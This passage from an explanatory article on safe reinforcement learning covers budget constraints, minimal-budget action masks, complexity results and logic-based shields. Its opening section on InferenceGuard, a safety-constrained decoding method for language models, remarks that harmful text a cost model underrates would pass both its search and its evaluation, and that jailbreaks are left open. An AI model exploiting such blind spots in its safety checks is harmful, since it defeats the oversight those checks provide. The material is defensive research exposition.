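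InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches for a good answer instead. It samples 32-token continuations, scores them, and keeps the best quarter to continue from. A small critic network uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the budget will last to the end of the answer and how good the answer will be. A continuation gets the penalty $n$ if its predicted chance of staying within budget is 50% or less. For a finished answer, the search uses the actual remaining budget instead of the critic's prediction.

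The theorems follow those of Sauté RL, with an added proof that a policy based on the model's internal state is also valid for the text itself. Almost-sure safety again requires an infinite penalty and an optimal policy of finite cost. Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is looser than the usual meaning, probability one.

Each answer in the experiments had a budget of 10, and the prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety data set. Every answer from Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, stayed within the budget, as did 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. Both results were the best among the methods compared, but about one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers still exceeded the budget.

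This can happen because the search continues even when it finds no acceptable continuation. If every sample in a round is unacceptable, it tries again with more varied samples, and after the last round it proceeds with the ones it has. It has no equivalent of the robot's retreat, which is always available and has zero cost. A fixed refusal could serve this purpose if the cost model scored it at zero.

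Ji and colleagues used one cost model to train the critic, guide the search and score the results, so the 100% means only that, by this model's scores, no answer had a total cost above 10. A person might still find some of the answers harmful, because a harmful text that the cost model underrates would pass both the search and the evaluation. Their guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, and they leave jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) to future work.

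## Working out which actions the budget can cover

A finite penalty discourages the robot from overspending but doesn't prevent it. A designer who knows each action's possible outcomes can instead calculate in advance which actions the remaining budget covers and remove the rest from the robot's choices. Castellano and colleagues reduce this calculation to one number for each state and action.

### The minimal required budget

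The minimal required budget $k_*(s,a)$ is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain to stay within the limit afterwards. A larger budget never makes an action less safe, so the designer can store this one number for each state and action instead of a separate answer for every possible budget.

Suppose that each step causes either one damage or none, and that action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. There it can choose whichever action needs the least, so it must arrive with at least $\min_{a'} k_*(s',a')$. If damage is possible on the way, it needs one unit more. Chance decides which state comes next, so the budget has to cover the worst possibility:

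$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[\,d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\,\Big].$$

Here $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the step from $s$ to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The equation resembles the Bellman equation for rewards, but it takes a maximum over the possible next states instead of an average, so the probabilities matter only in determining which outcomes are possible.

For the delivery robot, the calculation runs backwards from Goal, where no more damage can occur. Retreating from the corridor causes no damage, so it needs 0. Pushing may cause one damage, so it needs 1. The short route may also cause one damage, and it leads to the corridor, where the robot can retreat for nothing:

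$$k_*(\text{Start},\text{short}) = 1 + \min(1, 0) = 1.$$

The long route needs 0.

### Why the calculation starts from zero

Working backwards is possible here because the robot never returns to a state it has left. In most problems the agent can return to earlier states, so the values depend on one another. Castellano and colleagues therefore start with every $k(s,a)$ set to 0 and repeatedly insert the current values into the right-hand side of the equation to get new ones, until nothing changes.

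The starting point matters because the equation has many solutions. In the formal model, once the robot reaches Goal it stays there for ever, without reward or damage, so the equation for Goal only requires its value to equal itself. Both 0 and 5 satisfy this. If the designer starts with 5 everywhere, the calculation settles on 5 for the long route and for retreating, and on 6 for the short route and for pushing. These values satisfy every equation, but a mask based on them would block every action for a robot with a budget of 1.

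Starting from zero avoids this. After $n$ rounds, the value of an action is the lowest limit on damage that the agent can guarantee over the next $n$ steps if it takes that action first. The values never fall from one round to the next and never exceed $k_*$. Castellano and colleagues prove that the values converge to $k_*$. Any starting values below $k_*$ would also work, but only zero is known to be low enough before the calculation.

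Some values never stop rising. Suppose the robot gets a wheel stuck, and each attempt to free it causes one unit of damage and succeeds half the time. The run ends with probability one, but the number of attempts has no upper limit, so no finite budget covers every possible run. The calculation produces 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A designer with a fixed budget $B$ can stop the growth by replacing any value above $B+1$ with $B+1$ in each round. This leaves the mask unchanged, because an action that needs $B+1$ or more exceeds the budget whatever the exact figure. The calculation must then finish, since every round except the last raises at least one value and each value can rise at most $B+1$ times. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a budget of 5, that makes at most about 60,000 rounds. The capped values are valid only for budgets up to $B$, whereas the uncapped $k_*$ works for any budget.

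### The exact mask

The mask allows an action $a$ in the augmented state $(s,K)$ if $k_*(s,a) \le K$, and blocks it otherwise. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget keeps the limit almost surely exactly when it never takes a blocked action. (Its choices in augmented states that no run can reach make no difference.)

One half of the proof is a short calculation. If the agent takes an allowed action and suffers damage $c$, which is 0 or 1, then

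$$K - c \;\ge\; k_*(s,a) - d(s,a,s') \;\ge\; \min_{a'} k_*(s',a').$$

The new remaining budget therefore covers at least one action in the next state. The same holds after every later step, so the agent never runs out of allowed actions and its budget never falls below zero. The only further requirement is that the initial budget cover at least one action in the initial state.

The other half follows from the definition. If $k_*(s,a)$ is greater than $K$, then some chain of possible outcomes exceeds the budget, whatever the agent does after taking $a$. The mask therefore blocks nothing that a safe policy could do, so the best policy under the mask is the best safe policy. With a budget of 1, the robot can still take the short route and earn its 9 on average, because the mask blocks pushing only from (Corridor, 0).

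The mask is based on the worst outcome, but the budget falls only when damage happens. Castellano and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of their left/right example in which going left causes damage with probability 0.6 instead of every time. Going left still requires a budget of 1, because it can cause one damage and the agent can then avoid more by going right. An agent with a budget of 5 keeps going left until it has suffered five damages. It earns at least 5, and about 8.3 on average.

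The same numbers can also make learning more efficient. If every action in a state needs more than the initial budget, no safe policy visits that state, and the learning algorithm can leave it out of its search.

### A mask that checks only the next step

A simpler mask compares the remaining budget with the damage the next action might cause and ignores any later damage. Stopping the calculation above after its first round gives this mask.

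The two masks are the same for the original robot because it can always retreat. Now suppose the robot cannot retreat, so pushing is its only action in the corridor.

| Action | Start of calculation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| short | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| push | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The short route now needs 2 units of budget, one for the route itself and one for the push that has to follow. With a budget of 1, the exact mask allows only the long route, which earns a reward of 2.

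The one-step mask uses the values from round 1, so it allows the short route with a budget of 1. One run in ten then reaches (Corridor, 0), where the mask blocks the only action. If the designer's software lets the robot push anyway, 2% of the runs that take the short route exceed the budget, the same share as without a mask.

Looking two steps ahead would solve the problem here, but not in general. If the robot had to pass through five such corridors in a row, with no way out, the last corridor would affect the need at Start only after six rounds. Stopping early can only make the calculation too permissive, because the values approach $k_*$ from below. The designer has to continue until a full round leaves every value unchanged.

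McMahan and Zhu show that checking only the next step never leads the agent into a dead end if every state has an action that is certain to use none of the budget. This condition is common, and a delivery robot can often meet it by stopping where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

### Fuel, refuelling and other real-valued costs

Counting damages in whole units is too coarse for quantities such as fuel. McMahan and Zhu allow each cost to be any real number, positive or negative. With a fixed number of steps $H$, their anytime constraint is

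$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{t} c_h \le B \ \text{ for all } t \le H\Big] = 1.$$

For a car, the cost of a road is the fuel the car uses on it, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling has a negative cost. Suppose the car uses 30 litres on the way to a filling station, takes on 30, and then uses 10 more. The total cost is 10 litres, but a car with a 10-litre tank would never reach the station.

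With a small change, the equation for the minimal required budget handles this case as well. Let $k_h(s,a)$ be the budget that action $a$ needs at step $h$, with no further need after the last step. Then

$$k_h(s,a) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{s',\,c}\big[\,c + \min_{a'} k_{h+1}(s',a')\,\big]\Big),$$

where the inner maximum covers all possible next states and costs. The last road needs 10 litres. Refuelling needs $\max(0, -30 + 10) = 0$, and the first road needs 30, which is the correct size for the tank. The outer maximum is necessary because fuel bought later can't make up for an empty tank now.

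In this basic form, the car can fill up beyond the capacity of its tank, because the running total may fall below zero. McMahan and Zhu also treat constraints with a lower limit at every step, and a lower limit of zero would prevent overfilling.

McMahan and Zhu build the augmented states forwards from the start of the run instead of computing minimal budgets, and they track the total cost so far, $\bar c$, in place of the remaining budget. They begin with the initial state and a total of 0. At each step, for every pair $(s,\bar c)$ found so far, they consider each action whose possible costs all keep the total within $B$ and add every pair it can lead to. The total could in principle be any real number, but if each action has finitely many possible costs, only finitely many totals can occur.

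Because this procedure checks only one step ahead, it can include dead ends. For the robot without a retreat, it includes the corridor with one damage already suffered. The dead ends do no harm in the next stage, in which an ordinary planning algorithm works backwards through the augmented states:

$$V_h(s,\bar c) = \max_{a\ \text{allowed}} \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s',\,\bar c + c)\big] \Big\}.$$

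A pair with no allowed action has the value $-\infty$. The short route leads to such a pair with probability 0.1, so its expected value is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-\infty) = -\infty$, and the planner chooses the long route. McMahan and Zhu prove that this method always finds the best policy that satisfies the anytime constraint. If the initial state has the value $-\infty$, no such policy exists, and the algorithm reports this.

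McMahan and Zhu point out that any standard learning algorithm can replace the planner, but they leave open the problem of learning without violations. A learner that doesn't know the model can't work backwards from the dead ends, so it only discovers them by reaching them. A designer who has a model can avoid this problem by computing the minimal budgets first and using them to mask the learner's actions.

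### Why the best safe policy can be hard to find

With a single budget, computing the mask is quick even when the costs are real numbers. Choosing the most rewarding of the allowed actions can be much harder, because the best choice may depend on exactly how much the agent has spent, and the number of possible totals can double with every step.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit.

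A knapsack problem can be written as a decision process with a single state, two actions and one step per item. At step $i$, the agent either takes item $i$, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, or leaves it, with no reward or cost. The budget is the bag's capacity. A policy stays within budget exactly when the items it takes fit in the bag, so the best policy within budget gives the best selection. Randomizing the choices doesn't help, as under any anytime constraint.

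Suppose the capacity is 10 and the agent sees three items in turn. The first weighs 6 and is worth 30, and the other two each weigh 5 and are worth 24. The first has the highest value for its weight, but an agent that takes it has no room for another item and ends with 30, while an agent that leaves it can take the other two and end with 48. Taking the first item needs a budget of 6 and leaving it needs 0, so the mask allows both and doesn't help the agent choose between them.

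This construction is deterministic, and the difficulty comes from the number of different totals the weights can produce. If each of $H$ steps causes either no damage or one unit, the total can take only $H+1$ values, and planning is fast. If each step instead causes either no damage or a set amount that doubles from one step to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), thirty steps can produce more than a billion totals.

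McMahan and Zhu call the largest number of totals that can occur at any one step the cost diversity $D$. Their planning algorithm takes time proportional to $H S^2 A n D$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $n$ is the largest number of different costs that one action can have. If the computer stores every cost with $k$ binary digits, and there are $m$ separate budgets, then

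$$D \le H^m\, 2^{(k+1)m}.$$

This is because all costs are then multiples of one smallest unit, so many action sequences have the same total cost. The problem is tractable as long as $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

McMahan and Zhu observe that their exact algorithm takes polynomial time on any real computer, because real computers use a fixed number of digits. They add that it can still require too much computation to be practical. For example, with 100 steps and one budget, the bound on the number of totals is 51,200 for 8 digits and about 860 billion for 32 digits.

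A designer with a single budget can also accept a slightly lower reward. McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) presents a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for almost-sure and anytime constraints, among others. Such a scheme stays within the budget and gets as close to the best reward as the designer wishes, in time polynomial in the problem's size and the accuracy required.

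### Two budgets at once

With two budgets, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the partition problem, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. At step $i$, the agent has to subtract the $i$-th number from one of the two budgets, each of which starts at half the sum of the list. If one budget has anything left at the end, the other must have been exceeded, so a policy stays within both budgets only if it divides the list into two groups with equal sums.

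For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, each budget is 5, and one valid division charges the 3 and one of the 2s to the first budget. For several hundred very large numbers, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a division or show that none exists in a reasonable time.

This result also rules out giving up some reward to find a safe policy faster. If it is hard to find even one safe policy, it is also hard to find one whose reward is within any given distance of the best.

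The minimal required budget is harder to calculate when there is more than one budget. With one budget, the agent can always compare two actions and pick the one that needs less. With separate fuel and damage budgets, one action may need 3 litres of fuel and 1 unit of damage, while another needs 1 litre and 3 units. Neither requirement is smaller, so the calculation has to keep both, and a single threshold per action no longer describes the mask. The list of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

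The proof does not apply if every state has an action that uses neither budget. The agent can then always take that action, so finding a safe policy is trivial. Finding the best safe policy is still NP-hard, because the knapsack construction includes such an action at every step.

### Overspending by a small amount

McMahan and Zhu get around these results by relaxing the limit. Their approximate algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, which greatly reduces the number of different totals. It also stops counting once the remaining steps can't use up the budget that is left.

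Each step adds an error of less than $\ell$, so after $H$ steps the true total exceeds the recorded one by at most $H\ell$. If $\ell = \varepsilon/H$, no run exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$. With four steps and $\varepsilon = 2$, for example, the unit is 0.5. Four actions that cost 2.6 each then have a recorded total of 10, which fits a budget of 10, although the true total is 10.4.

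Rounding down can only make a policy appear to use less of the budget, so every policy that keeps the real limit remains available, and the algorithm's policy earns at least as much reward as the best of them. That policy may exceed the original limit, but the overspending is bounded with certainty, unlike when a constraint allows a small probability of an arbitrarily large violation. A bounded excess is acceptable for a car with a few litres of fuel in reserve, but if the budget marks the point at which a bridge collapses, the designer can't use the policy as it stands.

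The obvious fix is to run the same algorithm with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$, so that total spending stays within $B$ even if the policy overspends. The policy is then safe, but McMahan and Zhu can guarantee only the best reward achievable with the smaller budget. That may be far less than the best reward for $B$ when costs come in large units, as the robot's do.

The approximation runs in polynomial time only if the largest possible cost isn't too large. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if all costs are whole numbers and $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, a policy that spends at most $B + \varepsilon$ spends at most $B$, and the approximate algorithm would have to solve the knapsack problem exactly.

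For large costs, the designer can instead limit the overspending to a percentage of the budget. This works as long as no single cost is many times larger than the budget. The condition is mild when costs are never negative, because a safe policy then can't incur a cost above $B$. With refuelling, however, a very large negative cost can offset very large positive ones, and McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is then NP-hard again, even with overspending allowed.

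The tests used random knapsack problems with costs and rewards between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximation, which allows overspending of up to 10%, handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds. However, the budget in that test was 100, which 100 steps can't exceed when each costs at most 1. The time therefore reflects the amount of bookkeeping, not how well the algorithm handles difficult choices.

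In a second, more informative comparison, McMahan and Zhu ran both the version that may overspend and the version with the reduced budget, using budgets of 0.1 and 10 and up to 50 steps. The best safe reward always lies between the rewards of these two versions, and those two rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials. Keeping strictly to the limit therefore reduced the reward only slightly on these random problems.

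### Combining different kinds of limit

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to mixtures of constraints. Its lay summary gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected-cost limit on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear and tear.

The result is a bicriteria approximation, which may miss both the best reward and the limit $B$ by stated amounts. If $V^*$ is the best reward under the original constraint, an $(\alpha,\beta)$ approximation either finds a policy with reward at least $V^* - \alpha$ and cost at most $B + \beta$, or correctly reports that no policy satisfies the constraint. McMahan's algorithm achieves $(0,\varepsilon)$ in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed, so it loses no reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Matching hardness results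 show that this is the best possible guarantee unless P = NP.

McMahan and Zhu had already reached the same guarantee in 2024 for almost-sure and anytime constraints alone. The new results concern chance constraints, deterministic policies with several expected-cost limits, and combinations of different constraint types. For a chance constraint, the algorithm relaxes the budget and the permitted risk, so the probability of spending more than $B + \varepsilon$ is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, the risk could be twice what the designer asked for.

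Tracking past spending is not enough for these combinations, because an expected cost also depends on what would have happened in other runs. McMahan therefore gives the agent an artificial budget $b$ for its remaining costs. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state. Under an expected-cost constraint, the immediate cost plus the average of the assigned budgets must not exceed $b$. Under an almost-sure constraint, the immediate cost plus the largest assigned budget must not exceed $b$.

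Suppose the agent has a budget of 1, and its next action has zero cost but leads to one of two corridors with equal probability. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent can assign a budget of 2 to the more rewarding corridor and 0 to the other, because the average is 1. An almost-sure constraint limits each corridor to 1, and the agent gains nothing by assigning less, so the artificial budget equals the remaining budget.

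Dividing a budget among many next states is a kind of knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm handles the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums, which keeps the number of cases manageable for one or two constraints. Each further constraint multiplies the bound on the running time by at least the product of the number of steps, the number of states, and the range of costs measured in rounding units. With 100 steps, 1,000 states and a range of 100 units, the bound grows by a factor of at least ten million. For continuous states, the algorithm also has to divide the state space into small cells, and the guarantee weakens to $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, so the policy may lose a little reward as well as exceed the budget.

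## Building a shield from a model and a written rule

A budget limits a total, but many safety rules restrict the order or timing of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to enforce such rules with a shield computed from a rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Bloem and others had proposed shields for conventional control systems in 2015. The 2017 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2018, adapted them to agents that are still learning.

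Its main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed one lets in nothing. The agent opens and closes the valve, and has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

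### Rules that fail in finite time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathsf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ that it holds now and at every later step, and $\mathsf{F}\,p$ that it holds now or at some later step. With one step per second, the rule for the tank is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(level>0)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}(level<100)\\
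&\wedge\ \mathsf{G}\big((open\wedge\mathsf{X}\,close)\to(\mathsf{XX}\,close\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,close)\big)\\
&\wedge\ \mathsf{G}\big((close\wedge\mathsf{X}\,open)\to(\mathsf{XX}\,open\wedge\mathsf{XXX}\,open)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. The third line is the same rule for opening.

This formula belongs to the safety fragment of LTL, the set of formulas for which every violating run has a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a finite beginning after which the run violates the formula however it continues. For example, if the valve is open, then closed, then open again in three successive seconds, the run has already broken the rule.

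"The robot eventually reaches Goal" becomes a safety rule only when it has a deadline, because otherwise a robot that has not arrived yet may still do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. Without a deadline, it is hard to say when a shield should step in, since the drone might have reached the target by itself a little later. Even then, a shield can keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer reach the target, such as those where the battery is too low for the remaining distance.

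### An automaton that follows the rule

Software can translate a safety formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the run one step at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. The automaton enters an error state when the run breaks the rule.

For the tank, the automaton has to remember the valve's position and whether the agent may change it yet. Six states are enough:

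- open and free to close, or closed and free to open;
- open for one second or for two, and not yet free to close;
- closed for one second or for two, and not yet free to open.

The automaton that Alshiekh and colleagues use also enters the error state if the water level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres. This range is one litre narrower at each end than the formula allows.

A safety budget is a simple rule of the same kind. For the delivery robot with a budget of 1, the automaton has one state for no damage, another for one instance of damage, and an error state for two. Adding the remaining budget to the robot's state is therefore a special case of adding the automaton's state.

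### Combining the rule with a model of the tank

The automaton can only detect a violation, so to predict one the designer also needs an abstraction, a finite model of how the environment may behave. The tank's abstraction divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre. Level 5, for example, means at least 5 litres and less than 6. Each second, the level stays the same or falls by one band if the valve is closed, and stays the same or rises by one or two bands if it is open.

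The designer then combines the two machines into one whose states are pairs, such as "level 5, valve closed for one second". Six rule states and 100 levels make 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state for broken rules and another for observations that contradict the abstraction, for a total of 602 states.

The next step is to treat the combination as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent chooses which of the possible outcomes occurs. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone in the wind. Flying north from a certain cell takes the drone to a free cell with probability $p$ and into a building with probability $1-p$. In the game, the opponent picks one of the two cells. Dropping the probabilities does not change the result, because whether a policy is safe with probability one depends only on which outcomes are possible.

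### Finding the safe set

Let $W_0$ contain every state in which the agent has not broken the rule. Each round keeps only the states that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all survived the previous round:

$$W_{n+1} = \{\,g \in W_n : \text{some action has all its possible outcomes in } W_n\,\}.$$

The agent can obey the rule for at least $n$ more steps from any state in $W_n$. When a round removes no states, those remaining form the safe set $W$, from which the agent can obey the rule forever. Stopping before then would leave unsafe states in the set, just as stopping the minimal-budget calculation early makes a mask too permissive.

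For the tank, levels 0 and 99 count as violations, so the calculation starts with levels 1 to 98.

| Valve | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open for 1 second, not free | 97, 98 | 95, 96 | 1–94 |
| Open for 2 seconds, not free | 97, 98 | none | 1–96 |
| Open, free to close | none | none | 1–98 |
| Closed for 1 second, not free | 1 | 2 | 3–98 |
| Closed for 2 seconds, not free | 1 | none | 2–98 |
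| Closed, free to open | none | none | 1–98 |

Round 1 removes the states that could break the rule in the next second. For instance, if the level is 1 and the valve must stay closed, the level may fall to 0. Round 2 removes the case where the level is 2 and the valve has been closed for one second, because the level may fall to 1 while the valve still has to stay closed for another second. Round 3 removes nothing, so 579 of the 588 starting states remain.

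The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set. When the valve is open and free to close, the shield therefore allows closing it only at level 4 or above. At level 3, closing the valve could take the level to 2, then 1, then 0, before the agent may open it again. The state is still safe because the agent can leave the valve open.

When the valve is closed and free to open, the shield allows opening only below 93 litres, since three seconds of filling can add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits of 4 and 93 litres. If the automaton followed the formula exactly, closing would be safe above 3 litres and opening below 94.

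For the delivery robot, with or without a retreat, the same calculation gives the exact mask.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield maximally permissive if it allows every safe policy, meaning that it leaves all of the policy's choices unchanged. For safety with probability one, the shield described above has this property.

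To see why, suppose the shield blocks an action. Then at least one possible outcome is a violation or a state that the calculation removed. In a state removed in round 1, every action may break the rule immediately. In a state removed in round 2, every action may break the rule or lead to a state removed in round 1, and so on for later rounds. So whatever the agent does after the blocked action, some finite chain of possible outcomes ends in a violation.

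That chain has positive probability, so any policy with a positive probability of taking the blocked action also has a positive probability of breaking the rule. A safe policy has zero probability of breaking the rule, so the shield never blocks it.

The shield also has to make every remaining policy safe. As with the exact mask, an allowed action always leads to a state that has at least one allowed action, so the agent can choose among allowed actions in any way, even at random. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states this as a proposition and notes that the agent is safe both during and after learning. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that shields which replace unsafe actions also interfere no more than necessary, whichever safe action they substitute.

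The argument works because the agent can switch between safe policies without becoming unsafe. One safe policy may keep the tank nearly full and another may keep it nearly empty, but both stay in the safe set at every step. If the rule permits a small risk, switching can add up the risks of two policies. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can then be both safe and maximally permissive.

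Even a maximally permissive shield may leave the agent little freedom. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield that must keep the agent safe with probability one may have to block most actions, because it rules out any action after which some risk, however small, is unavoidable.

The property also depends on the abstraction. Suppose the shield blocks an action that is harmless in the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that there is another environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent. A designer who knows only the abstraction therefore can't block less without risking a violation, though a designer with a more precise model might be able to.

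### What the abstraction can leave out

The tank's abstraction leaves out the heater, because energy use affects only the reward. Koenighofer and colleagues say that a drone's shield may not need the temperature or the location of the destination. The abstraction can therefore be much smaller than the agent's environment. It can even be finite when the environment has infinitely many states, as with the tank, whose water level is a real number.

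The abstraction must include every outcome that can occur and matters for the rule. It may also include outcomes that never occur, but these can make the shield stricter. If the designer were unsure about the inflow and assumed up to 3 litres per second instead of 2, three seconds of filling could add 9 litres. The shield would then allow opening only below 90 litres instead of 93.

Overly cautious assumptions can leave no safe set. Suppose the designer assumes that up to 2 litres per second could flow out, while an open valve might let in only 1. The opponent could then lower the level by at least one litre every second, whatever the agent did, and the calculation would eventually remove every state. Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists when there is no safe action, and that the practical solution is to relax the requirement if possible. Here the designer could also measure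 the outflow more accurately.

Leaving out a real outcome is worse because the shield may then allow an unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues count any observation that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. In the resulting state, every action counts as safe, so the shield stops blocking anything. If the tank leaked 5 litres in one second, for example, the shield would no longer prevent the agent from closing the valve when the level is low. A designer who wants a safe response to such surprises has to add it separately.

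The model's states must also correspond correctly to the real world. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked as collisions, but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. How to obtain a trustworthy abstraction, and whether an agent can learn one, is a separate problem.

### How the cost grows

Finding the safe set is fast relative to the size of the game. A program can count the actions that are still safe in each state. When it removes a state, it looks up the actions that may lead there and crosses them out. If that leaves another state with no safe actions, the program removes that state too. It follows each transition backwards only once. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives the complexity of creating and solving the game as $O(|S|)$, proportional to the number of game states. If the agent and the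 shield can see the current state without delay, the shield needs no further memory.

Shields are difficult to build because every rule multiplies the number of states. A three-second holding time requires six rule states, and a one-minute holding time requires 120, which would increase the tank's 600 pairs to 12,000. If the designer kept the three-second holding time but also limited the valve to ten changes per run, the automaton would need a counter with 11 values, which would increase the 600 pairs to 6,600.

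According to *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, the size of an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula, or roughly $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$. Smaller automata can recognise some violations later than necessary, but a shield built from one would still be safe because the game calculation removes states from which a violation has become unavoidable. However, the shield's automaton must also be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each step it reads, and making an automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially.

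Limits on speed and acceleration are another source of growth. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) consider a car on a road between two walls. A position near a wall may be safe for a slow car but not for a fast one that can't brake hard enough. If the model records only positions, calculating the speed takes two consecutive positions, the acceleration three, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) four.

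A limit that involves $k+1$ positions needs a shield that stores the last $k$ of them. Cano and colleagues prove that less memory isn't enough in general. To find the allowed actions, their algorithm checks every combination of stored sequence, action and possible next position, up to $|S|^{k+1}|A|$ combinations for $|S|$ positions and $|A|$ actions. With 100 positions and 5 actions, that is 50,000 combinations for a speed limit and 500 million for a limit on jerk.

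They reduce this work by checking the limits in order. If a sequence of positions already involves an unsafe speed, they don't need to check its acceleration. In their experiments, this took substantially less work than a simpler method that stores all $k+1$ positions and checks every limit at once.

Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

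### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | 2 seconds |
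| Water tank | Keep the level and holding-time limits | Under 1 second |
| Pac-Man-like maze, 18×5 | Don't touch the ghost | Under 7 seconds |

The car moved 3 pixels per step in a square area 480 pixels wide, and the shield only needed data on which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. On the water tank, two standard learning algorithms found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the maze, Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode.

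The 2017 version also includes the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Shielding prevented all violations of the rule and didn't change the agent's performance.

The shields used exact models of the two grids, so the proof already implied that no violations would occur there. These tests mainly show that the software worked and that a shield can speed up learning. They provide little evidence of how a shield performs when its model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that some such knowledge is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment's state.

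### Computing a shield with current tools

For years, using a shield in an RL experiment required a lot of extra programming. Tempest, a program that computes shields for probabilistic environments, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to connect to their own training code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection. The paper also provides MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents, based on the popular MiniGrid library.

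For these grid worlds, a user needs only three steps:

1. A single command exports the grid world as a model in PRISM, a text language for probabilistic systems. If the world contains other actors, the exported model treats them as opponents.
2. The user states the property, such as "the agent eventually enters lava", and the tool calculates the risk of each action in each state.
3. The user chooses a threshold and places a wrapper around the environment. At every step, the wrapper gives the learning algorithm a mask of the allowed actions.

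The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most the threshold. When the property has no time limit, a threshold of 0 allows the same actions as the game above, because $p_{\min}(s')$ is zero exactly when $s'$ is in the safe set. If the delivery robot has already been damaged once, pushing has a risk of 0.2 and retreating has a risk of 0, so this threshold blocks pushing. The short route has a risk of 0 because the robot can retreat afterwards.

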